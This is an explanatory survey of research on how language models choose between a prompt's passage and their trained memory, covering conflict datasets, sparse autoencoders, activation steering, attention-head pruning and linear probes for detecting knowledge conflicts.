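# Sparse features that signal and control whether a language model follows its context or its memory

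## Memory, context and sparse autoencoders

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or from the text in the prompt. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the answer follows one or the other, or occasionally neither. Since October 2024, researchers have studied these conflicts with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many components. They have looked for components that correlate with each outcome and edited them to change the answer.

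*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a *knowledge conflict*, in which a passage supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and in the accompanying passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. A model could answer "Taiwan" from the passage or "Germany" from its training data, and in the paper's example it answers "Germany". The paper's terms for these two sources are still used. *Parametric knowledge* means facts that a model can state from its weights (its parameters) with no passage in the prompt, and *contextual knowledge* means facts stated in the prompt.

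Experiments often show a model the same question twice, once with a passage that agrees with the model's memory and once with a passage that contradicts it. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) therefore write each test item as five parts, $(Q, E_M, M, E_C, C)$, where E stands for evidence.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
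|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | the question | Who did US fight in world war 1? |
| $E_M$ | a passage that agrees with the model's memory | The United States declared war on Germany … |
| $M$ | the memory answer | Germany |
| $E_C$ | a passage that contradicts the model's memory | The United States declared war on Taiwan … |
| $C$ | the context answer | Taiwan |

The memory answer is true in this example, but memory can also be out of date, because a model's weights stop changing when training ends. A model trained before an election will name the old office-holder, while a news report in the prompt names the new one. Engineers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document collection and places them in the prompt, partly to fix this. But the passage may also be out of date, or somebody may have made it up. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) point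 to the growing volume of machine-written falsehoods on the web. Always pushing a model towards its passage would do harm in such cases, so Zhao and colleagues try to steer both towards the passage and towards memory.

In this literature, an answer is *faithful* if the supplied passage supports it, whether or not the passage is true. The false answer "Taiwan" is therefore faithful, while the true answer "Germany" is not. In papers that report higher accuracy after steering, "accuracy" often means faithfulness. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a switch to the passage's answer as a success, and lists among its limitations the assumption that the model should follow the retrieved evidence.

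### Building a conflict

Most of the experiments use artificial conflicts, and two datasets recur. NQ-Swap is based on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues use named-entity recognition software to keep only questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location. They then replace every mention of the original answer in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the new correct answer. In the policy they call corpus substitution, the substitute is a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter in a passage about the gates of heaven. NQ-Swap holds about 4,000 items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024), a paper on resolving such conflicts during text generation.

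The swap is easy to make and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, which allows a controlled comparison, but it damages some passages. Longpre and colleagues graded samples of 80 to 100 examples by hand and judged 84% of the corpus substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. When the graders answered from the passages themselves, they reached the intended answer for 82% of the substitutions and 91% of the originals. A model that followed every substituted passage perfectly would therefore still miss some of the reference answers.

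Hong and colleagues built Macnoise because swapping an entity without changing the surrounding text can make a passage inconsistent. For example, one Wikipedia passage says that Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond. The swapped version names Patrick Denham as the founder but still calls his wife Gaye Raymond. In a manual check, they found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of entity-swapped passages and in none of the Macnoise passages.

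Macnoise consists of passages rewritten by language models, GPT-3.5-turbo for the training set and GPT-4 for the evaluation set. The prompt gives the model the role of a fiction writer and sets three rules: the new passage must still answer the question, be about as long as the original, and omit or negate the original answer. For example, the rewritten passage about Victoria's Secret names John and Gaye Thompson as the founders and changes later sentences to match. Of the altered passages in the sample, 45.2% kept most of the original text with minor edits, 24.0% swapped the answer cleanly in a way that fit the context, 21.9% were almost completely rewritten, and 8.9% added sentences to support the new answer. Macnoise passages misled GPT-3.5 more often than plain answer swaps did.

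One of the "counterfactual" rewrites is in fact true. The question is when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and the original passage gives 1995. GPT-4 replaced that passage with an account of the 2020 season, in which the Bills did win their division, so the reference answer was out of date.

In both datasets, an item with a conflicting passage differs from its partner in more than the conflict. The passage may contradict itself in NQ-Swap, and it is machine-written in Macnoise. Hong and colleagues worry that models trained on swapped passages will learn such cues instead of the conflict. Similarly, an internal component that responds differently to the two kinds of passage may be responding to these cues.

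### Checking memory and scoring answers

A conflict exists only if the model has the fact in memory. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, a preliminary study by the same group, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) test this "closed-book", giving the model the question without a passage, after three worked examples that fix the answer format. They use its answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, as $M$. For the steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues hold out 128 questions per model and dataset that the model answers correctly closed-book, and draw their worked examples from these. Each example pairs the memory answer with a passage that agrees with it, so the examples show how long an answer should be without indicating which source to prefer.

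Other filters give weaker evidence that the model remembers the answer, or they bias the test set more. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, but the model could have copied the answer from it. Zhang and colleagues kept items on which the model still gave the original answer after the passage was changed. The changed passage cannot have supplied that answer, but the resulting test set contains only cases in which the model followed its memory over the passage.

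Longpre et al. and Zhao et al. score answers by *exact match*, which requires the model's output to be identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. $\mathrm{EM}_C$ is the percentage of outputs that match $C$, and $\mathrm{EM}_M$ is the percentage that match $M$. On NQ-Swap, Meta's Llama 3 8B without steering scored 42.7 on $\mathrm{EM}_C$ and 26.6 on $\mathrm{EM}_M$, so nearly a third of its answers matched neither. Some of those answers may be wrong, but exact match would also reject "the German Empire" where the reference is "Germany". A fall in $\mathrm{EM}_M$ therefore doesn't prove that the model has started following the passage.

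Zhang and colleagues use a second language model, Qwen3-14B, instead of exact match to judge whether an answer is correct. This allows for differences in wording but introduces some randomness. They tested items on which the model had failed to follow the passage, yet a rerun without steering scored up to 2.67% rather than zero.

### The residual stream and the last token

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes each position by itself, and both add their output to the vector. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ computes

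$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \mathbf{h}^{l-1} + \mathbf{a}^{l} + \mathbf{m}^{l},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^l$ is the attention block's contribution and $\mathbf{m}^l$ the feed-forward block's. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Since the blocks add to the vector instead of overwriting it, something that one layer writes can remain available to layers much further up. An experimenter can add a vector of their own in the same way.

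There is one such vector for every token of the prompt, and the work on source choice concentrates on the last. A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each new token from the final-layer vector at the last position so far. When the prompt ends where the answer should begin, that vector determines the answer's first token, so whatever the passage and the model's memory contribute to that token must have reached the last position by the final layer. The first token often settles which source the answer follows, because answers such as "Germany" and "Taiwan" begin differently, but it settles less when the answer opens with "The". Both Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues read and edit the residual stream at this position.

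### Sparse autoencoders

The 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret one by one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) discusses superposition, the hypothesis that a model learns more features than a layer has dimensions and stores them as overlapping directions. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so this works only if few are active at once. Under this hypothesis, a single number contributes to many unrelated features.

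A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. Researchers train it on a large sample of residual-stream vectors from one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns a vector $\mathbf{h}$ with $d$ entries into a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$ with $n$ entries, and its decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}.$$

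The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and the vectors $\mathbf{f}_i$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each index $i$ is a *feature*. The number $z_i$ is its activation, which is zero on most inputs, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ is its *decoder vector*, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Zhao and colleagues' SAEs for the two Llama models have 131,072 features, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. They trained their own SAEs for Llama 2 7B, which took about 300 GPU-hours per layer, and used SAEs published by others for their other models.

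Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active features low. These aims conflict, because more active features allow a closer reconstruction. Early SAEs used ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, and penalised the sum of the activations. This penalty also shrank useful activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a threshold learned for that feature and leaves larger entries unchanged.

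A toy SAE with two dimensions and four features shows the difference. Let $\mathbf{h} = (3.1, 3.9)$, set all offsets to zero, and let the encoder take the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with each decoder vector.

| Feature | Decoder vector | Before $\sigma$ | ReLU | TopK, $k=1$ | JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 0 | 0 |
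| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK and JumpReLU both keep only feature 3, so the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.99, 3.98), close to the original. ReLU keeps all three features and reconstructs (6.09, 7.88), roughly double the original. An offset of −3.9 on every feature would turn off features 1 and 2, but it would also reduce feature 3 from 4.98 to 1.08.

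Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. The training loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, so evidence for this has to come from inspecting the trained features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that SAE features are on average easier to interpret than neurons, based on automated scores of how well a short description explains a feature's activity. These scores can be misleadingly high. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scores well although it is far too broad. There is also less reason to expect a single feature for a behaviour, such as following the passage, than for a concept tied to recognisable words. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small group of features, rather than one, governs source choice.

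### Steering with a feature

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without retraining. In the simplest form, which Zhang and colleagues use, the experimenter picks a feature $i$ and adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{f}_i.$$

The later layers then compute on $\mathbf{h}'$. The strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit, and Zhang and colleagues set it as a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation. To choose features, Zhao and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the model follows its context or its memory.

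The formula adds a vector to $\mathbf{h}$ itself, not to the SAE's reconstruction of it, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. The reconstruction is never complete, and even in the toy example an error of length 0.14 remains. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and when they ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

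This kind of edit can test whether a feature affects the answer, which a correlation cannot. A feature that is active before most context answers may be a by-product of the choice. If adding its decoder vector turns "Germany" into "Taiwan" across many questions, the direction does affect the outcome, but the feature may not act alone. With $\alpha = 2$ and feature 3, the toy vector moves from (3.1, 3.9) to (4.3, 5.5). Encoding the new vector gives 6.98 for feature 3, as intended. However, feature 2 also rises from 3.9 to 5.5, which is above its threshold of 4.5, so it becomes active too.

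## Earlier accounts and remedies, 2021 to mid-2024

Researchers first studied knowledge conflicts by counting how often a model's answer followed the passage and how often it followed memory. By early 2024 they were also looking for the parts of the model that produce each answer, and trying to change which answer the model gave without retraining it.

The usual measure is the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced:

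$$M_R = \frac{p_M}{p_M + p_C}$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_C$ are the shares of memory answers and context answers. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, so a model that gives the memory answer in 10% of cases, the context answer in 10%, and nonsense in the other 80% has a ratio of 50%.

### How often models follow memory

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a text-generating model, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. With the answers in the passages swapped, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Much of the memory that competed with the passage therefore came from the fine-tuning. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to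 at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was also higher when the retriever had supplied worse passages during training, presumably because the model had learned to answer without them.

They also found an early conflict signal. On 74% of the training questions, T5 was less confident in its answer to the swapped version than to the original. This held, to a lesser degree, even when it gave the memory answer.

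In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4, without fine-tuning them. They asked each model for its answer and a paragraph of supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. They kept an item only if a separate classifier confirmed that both texts supported their respective answers and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own paragraph.

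When Xie and colleagues only swapped the entity in a passage, the models tended to keep their memory answers, although the prompt told them to use the passage. Given a text that began "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The models tended to follow the coherent passages instead. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the ratio fell to between 1.7% and 15.8%, depending on the model, when the prompt included two passages that contradicted the model's memory and none that supported it.

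The ratio rose again when one passage supported memory and one opposed it, to 65.4% for GPT-4 and 43.0% for ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the order of the passages also mattered. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio was 33.3% with the supporting passage first and 82.8% with it second. Shortening the opposing passage to its bare answer reduced ChatGPT's share of context answers from 56.7% to 18.8%, but shortening the supporting passage in the same way left its share of memory answers almost unchanged.

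In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger multiple-choice test on twelve models, using passages written by Llama 3 70B. Zhao and colleagues cite it as showing that most models choose memory in under 10% of cases. The paper itself reports memory ratios below 50% for every model when the conflicting passage is the only one given. The exact ratios for Llama 2 70B are 9.45% for plain misinformation, 7.77% for passages set in the future and 3.73% for passages about a different bearer of the same name.

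The last two kinds are not quite contradictions. One passage reports that Anne Hathaway won a Hugo Award in 2033, and another reports that a writer with the same name won one. A model can accept either without giving up what it knows about the actress. When Su and colleagues supplied both passages and added the year or the description to the question, the ratio for Llama 3 70B fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. This drop is reasonable because the conflicting passage was now the one that answered the question.

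| Study | Models | Passage against memory | Answer format | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5, fine-tuned on similar questions | swapped entity | free text | 29.5% on training questions, 1.5% on new ones with unseen answers |
| Xie and colleagues | eight general-purpose models | two coherent passages | multiple choice | 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA |
| Su and colleagues | twelve models, 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters | one coherent passage | multiple choice | below 50% for all, 3.7% to 9.5% for Llama 2 70B |

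The wording of the passage explains part of the disagreement, because Xie and colleagues got both results from the same models. They suggest that a swapped passage still contains clues to the original answer, such as the Washington Monument. The rest of the disagreement is harder to attribute to one cause, because T5 had trained on some of the test questions and had to write out its answer, whereas the later models only had to pick from a list. The effect of size also depends on the set-up. Larger models kept to memory more often in both tests with swapped entities, but when Su and colleagues supplied one passage for each side, the ratio fell as the Llama 2 models grew. A model therefore has no fixed preference for one source that an internal feature could record.

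### Copying and recall inside the model

Two studies from February 2024 examined the models' attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position in the text and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, treat a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory as a competition between copying a word and recalling a fact. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on 10,000 facts that it completes correctly without the first sentence. With that sentence included, the model gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

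To compare the two answers across layers, they multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, the true answer ("Apple") appeared at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and the false answer ("Google") appeared at its own position in the first sentence. Attention blocks then carried both to the last token, where the false answer scored higher after the fifth layer. The most active heads all attended to the position of the false word, including the heads that favoured the true answer. Those heads mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple".

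Ortu and colleagues multiplied a few individual attention weights by a constant and left the rest of the model unchanged. This substantially strengthened recall. The result fits their account of the heads, since a head that suppresses the word it attends to will suppress it more when it attends to it more strongly.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about France's capital. They switched off parts of the model, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. Removing feed-forward blocks affected this probability in the early layers, and removing attention to the last token affected it in the middle and late layers.

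They then blocked the last token's attention to particular words. In the early and middle layers, the last token needed the relation in the question ("capital of") and then the subject ("France"). In later layers it used the passage. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the passage made it less likely. The two answers reached the last token by separate routes and came together there only in the later layers.

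In a variation that bears on confirmation bias, Jin and colleagues added a sentence that gave the true capital, so that the prompt supported both answers. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the added sentence instead of drawing it from the subject. An answer that agrees with memory may therefore come from the context, and counting such answers does not show which source the model used.

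To find the heads responsible, they estimated how much the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its prediction error) depends on the output $\mathbf{H}$ of each head:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathbf{H}^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{H}}\right|$$

Jin and colleagues computed $I$ once with the memory answer as the target and once with the context answer, and took the difference. Some late heads mattered mainly for the memory answer and others mainly for the context answer. They call these *memory heads* and *context heads*.

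Their method for changing the outcome, PH3, locates the heads more precisely with *path patching*. This technique replaces one head's output with its output on a different prompt, holds the other heads at their original values, and measures the change in the prediction. PH3 then prunes the unwanted heads, removing their output without altering any weights. It prunes context heads to favour memory, and memory heads to favour the passage. Across eight models, pruning context heads raised the average share of memory answers on the capital-city questions from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

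These large effects show that the heads help to cause the choice. However, the prompts were very simple, and the number of heads to prune is not fixed for a given model. Jin and colleagues tuned it, and the later benchmark *CUB* (2025) tuned it separately for every dataset and each direction. The two accounts also differ on how the heads favour the fact. Jin and colleagues say the heads recall it, while Ortu and colleagues say they suppress the competing answer.

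Heads may also be less specialised in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, the models in the original study. They found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, which was one of the models in the later SAE experiments.

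### Remedies that became baselines

In the earliest remedy, Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to T5's training data, enlarging it by about a quarter. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on ordinary news questions but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the original training questions. The training also shifts the model permanently toward the context, so an engineer cannot reverse the shift for a passage that looks unreliable.

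Putting worked examples in the prompt takes fewer resources. Each example pairs a passage that contradicts the model's memory with either the passage's answer or the remembered one. Zhao and colleagues used this as a baseline for their SAE method, along with several techniques that don't change the prompt.

One of these, *context-aware decoding* (CAD), runs the model twice for each new token, once with the passage $c$ and once without it. For a question $x$ and a candidate token $y$, it combines the two probabilities:

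$$P(y) \propto P(y\mid c,x)\left(\frac{P(y\mid c,x)}{P(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that $C$ and $M$ have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 with the passage, and 0.01 and 0.8 without it. The passage has made $C$ fifty times as likely and $M$ half as likely, and CAD exaggerates this shift. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that Zhao and colleagues chose for their Llama models, the odds of $C$ over $M$ rise from 1.25 to about 20:

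$$\frac{P(C)}{P(M)} = \frac{0.5}{0.4}\left(\frac{50}{0.5}\right)^{0.6} \approx 1.25 \times 15.8 \approx 20$$

A negative coefficient favours memory. Zhao and colleagues used −0.8 for this purpose, which makes $M$ about 32 times as likely as $C$. At −1, the passage has no influence.

CAD needs no access to the model's internal activity, but the second run requires more computation. CAD also promotes every word that the passage makes more likely, whether or not the word answers the question. For example, a stray word might have a probability of 0.02 with the passage and 0.0001 without it. That word is 25 times less likely than $C$ before CAD, but only about 11 times less likely after CAD with $\alpha = 0.6$.

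Two other baselines, ActAdd and TaskVec, edit the residual stream. In Zhao and colleagues' version, both begin with a set of conflicting prompts, which they sort by whether the model followed the passage or its memory. They average the vectors at the last token within each group, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_C$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_M$ for a given layer. To steer a new prompt towards the passage, ActAdd adds the difference between the averages, and TaskVec replaces the vector outright:

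$$\text{ActAdd: } \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \bar{\mathbf{h}}_C - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_M \qquad\qquad \text{TaskVec: } \mathbf{h}' = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_C$$

Exchanging $C$ and $M$ steers towards memory. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the averages are $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_C = (4, 1)$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_M = (1, 2)$, and two questions have the vectors (2, 5) and (0, −3). ActAdd moves them to (5, 4) and (3, −4), so the distance between them stays the same. TaskVec replaces both with (4, 1), which erases whatever the last token had gathered about each question, and the later layers have to collect it again from earlier positions. If Jin and colleagues are right that information about the question arrives before the answer does, a replacement between those two stages would be especially damaging.

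ActAdd avoids that loss, but the difference between two averages contains everything that distinguishes the two groups. If the model happened to follow the passage more often on questions about dates, adding the difference would also push other questions towards dates. The strength of the edit also matters. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) later steered with a similar difference and used a multiple ten times larger to restore recall than to induce copying.

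Neither ActAdd nor TaskVec changed the models' answers as effectively as the SAE method that Zhao and colleagues later proposed. The team suggested, but did not establish, that this was because ActAdd and TaskVec edit dense vectors. If the superposition hypothesis is right, even a small edit aimed at the choice between context and memory will disturb other behaviour. They therefore tried SAEs, which could split the averages into separate features and let them discard those that had little to do with the choice.

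## October 2024: probes find a conflict signal in the middle layers

Before editing any features, Zhao and colleagues ran a preliminary study to test whether a model's residual stream activations show that the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and whether they show in advance which source the answer will follow. The first could be true without the second, for example if the same signal appeared in every conflict whichever source won.

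The team answered both questions with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe doesn't change the model. If it can sort prompts into two groups using the activations alone, the activations must differ between the groups.

### Telling that a conflict exists

For the first question, Zhao and colleagues paired each question once with the supporting passage $E_M$ and once with the contradicting passage $E_C$. They recorded the activations at the last token, before the model had produced any of its answer. In every layer they took three vectors: the residual stream, the attention block's output and the feed-forward block's output. For each of these, they trained a logistic regression, which multiplies the vector $\mathbf{x}$ by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$ and turns the result into a probability:

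$$P(\text{conflict}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}}}$$

Training minimises the following loss, where $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda = 0.0003$:

$$-\log P(y\mid\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_1$$

The second term is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes weights to zero when they contribute little, so the probe uses fewer of the vector's 4,096 numbers. The team trained the probe with 20 random seeds and averaged the results. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

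That last precaution matters because the prompts come in pairs. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a similar probe and first split the prompts at random into training and test sets. Many test prompts then had a partner in the training set with almost the same text but the opposite label. At layer 8 the probe was right only 24% of the time, far worse than guessing. When Yen kept both versions of each question in the same set, accuracy at that layer rose to 56%.

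Zhao and colleagues' probes did no better than chance in the early layers of Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap. Accuracy began to rise at around layer 8, reached about 90% at layer 13 or 14 of 32, and then fell slightly towards the last layer. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on NQ-Swap, Macnoise and ConflictQA, a dataset from Xie and colleagues' study. In the steering paper, the team also found that accuracy rose and then fell in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

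After layer 14, probes on the attention and feed-forward outputs were clearly less accurate than probes on the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these later blocks add no information about the conflict. The residual stream can still carry information from earlier layers, which would explain why probes on it lose so little accuracy.

### Predicting which source will win

For the second question, Zhao and colleagues used only the prompts with contradicting passages. They sorted these by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer, and trained new probes to predict which answer it would give. The probes' performance improved gradually from the first layer and peaked around layer 16 or 17 for both Llama models, on both NQ-Swap and Macnoise.

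The source-choice probes peak two or three layers after the conflict signal does, so the team infers that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for this, because a peak only marks the layer where a linear classifier separates the groups best. It doesn't show that the later computation uses the earlier signal. The source-choice probes were also improving before the conflict signal appeared. They may have picked up something about the question, such as whether it is a kind the model usually answers from memory.

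Guessing is also easier here than in the first experiment, where the two groups were equally large. Going by Llama 3 8B's unsteered scores in the steering paper, a probe that always predicted "context" would be right 62% of the time on NQ-Swap and 79% of the time on Macnoise. Zhao and colleagues also plotted a fairer measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. Guessing therefore gives 0.5 whatever the groups' proportions.

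The result has some independent support. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that Tighidet and colleagues (2024) also predicted the source of an answer from a model's activations. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes their prompts, each of which contains a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by a request for the same fact. Tighidet and colleagues built each statement to contradict the answer that the model being tested gives without it, so the statement always conflicted with the model's memory.

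Zhao and colleagues found a further difference between the two outcomes in the shape of the residual stream. They measured this with *kurtosis*:

$$\text{kurtosis}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\bar{h}}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the vector's $d$ entries and $s$ is their standard deviation. The fourth power gives much more weight to entries far from the mean. A vector of 100 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a kurtosis of 1. A vector with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has the same Euclidean length but a kurtosis of about 98.

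Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3 8B, kurtosis was higher when the model followed the context than when it followed its memory. In Llama 2 7B, the difference began at layer 17. Two other measures of concentration, the Hoyer and Gini indices, gave the same result, and similar patterns appeared on Macnoise and ConflictQA. The overall size of the vectors did not differ significantly, and the attention and feed-forward outputs showed no such pattern.

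The team calls this a difference in "skewness", although in statistics that word normally means asymmetry. They do not settle on a cause. In Llama 3 8B the difference appears a few layers after the source-choice probes peak, so it may result from the choice. They later also used kurtosis and the conflict probes to examine steered activations.

### Disagreement with memory, or an odd passage

The conflict probes learned to tell altered passages from unaltered ones. They may be detecting disagreement with memory, as Zhao and colleagues interpret it, or oddities in the altered passages themselves. For example, a reader who had never heard of Victoria's Secret could still notice the mismatched surnames in the swapped passage about its founders. The probes might also be responding to low confidence, since Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was usually less confident after a swap.

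The substitute answers in NQ-Swap are answers to other questions in the dataset, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which names are fake. Macnoise passages don't have NQ-Swap's mismatched names, but a language model wrote only the contradicting passages, so a probe could learn to detect machine-written text instead of conflict. ConflictQA doesn't have that difference, because language models wrote both the supporting and the contradicting passages. The conflict signal rose and fell in the same way on all three datasets, so a flaw in one of them can't account for it. However, the team trained separate probes for each dataset, and these may have relied on different cues. Training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another would be a stricter test.

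A better control would swap names in passages about facts that the model doesn't know:

| | Model knows the fact | Model has no answer in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | no conflict, ordinary text | no conflict, ordinary text |
| Swapped passage | conflict, possibly odd text | no conflict, possibly odd text |

A probe that detects disagreement should respond to swapped passages only when they are about known facts, while one that detects oddness should respond whether or not the facts are known. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) contains suitable material for testing this. Some of its passages are about invented people and places, and its base model answered questions about these only at chance level. Others contradict facts the model knows. The paper used these passages to test a way of storing passages in extra weights. *MemoReason* also separates familiar entities from conflicting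 facts, but it measures only the models' answers.

The reverse control needs only original Wikipedia passages. When a model's closed-book answer is wrong, the passage contradicts its memory, and a probe for disagreement should respond even though the text is unaltered.

Researchers could also make both passages equally odd, for example by swapping a name that has nothing to do with the question. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used the same logic to test whether probes for grammatical sentences were simply detecting unusual sentences. It applied the probes to sentences that all had implausible meanings. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points on average, which suggests that the probes were tracking grammar.

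No published study appears to have run any of these controls on a conflict probe. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that statements agreeing and disagreeing with a model's memory form separate clusters in its activations, but it again created the disagreement by altering facts. It also fed in the statements themselves, so the clusters may reflect whether a statement is plausible. In its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two groups differed most at layer 32, the deepest layer measured, rather than in the middle. The divergence between them fell from 0.545 at layer 4 to 0.232 at layer 8, and was 0.655 at layer 32.

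Yen came closest to a control by testing an NQ-Swap probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on a different task. On new NQ-Swap questions, the probe was right 88% of the time at layer 20 and 82% at the last layer, a decline like the one Zhao and colleagues saw. Yen then changed a year in each of a set of biographies and told the model to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62.

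At the last layer, the NQ-Swap probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. But Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, and 95% of these scored between 0.09 and 0.91. A score of 0.09 separates the groups as well as 0.91 does, but in reverse order. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. At layer 20, one of the best layers for NQ-Swap, the probe scored 0.63, well within the random range.

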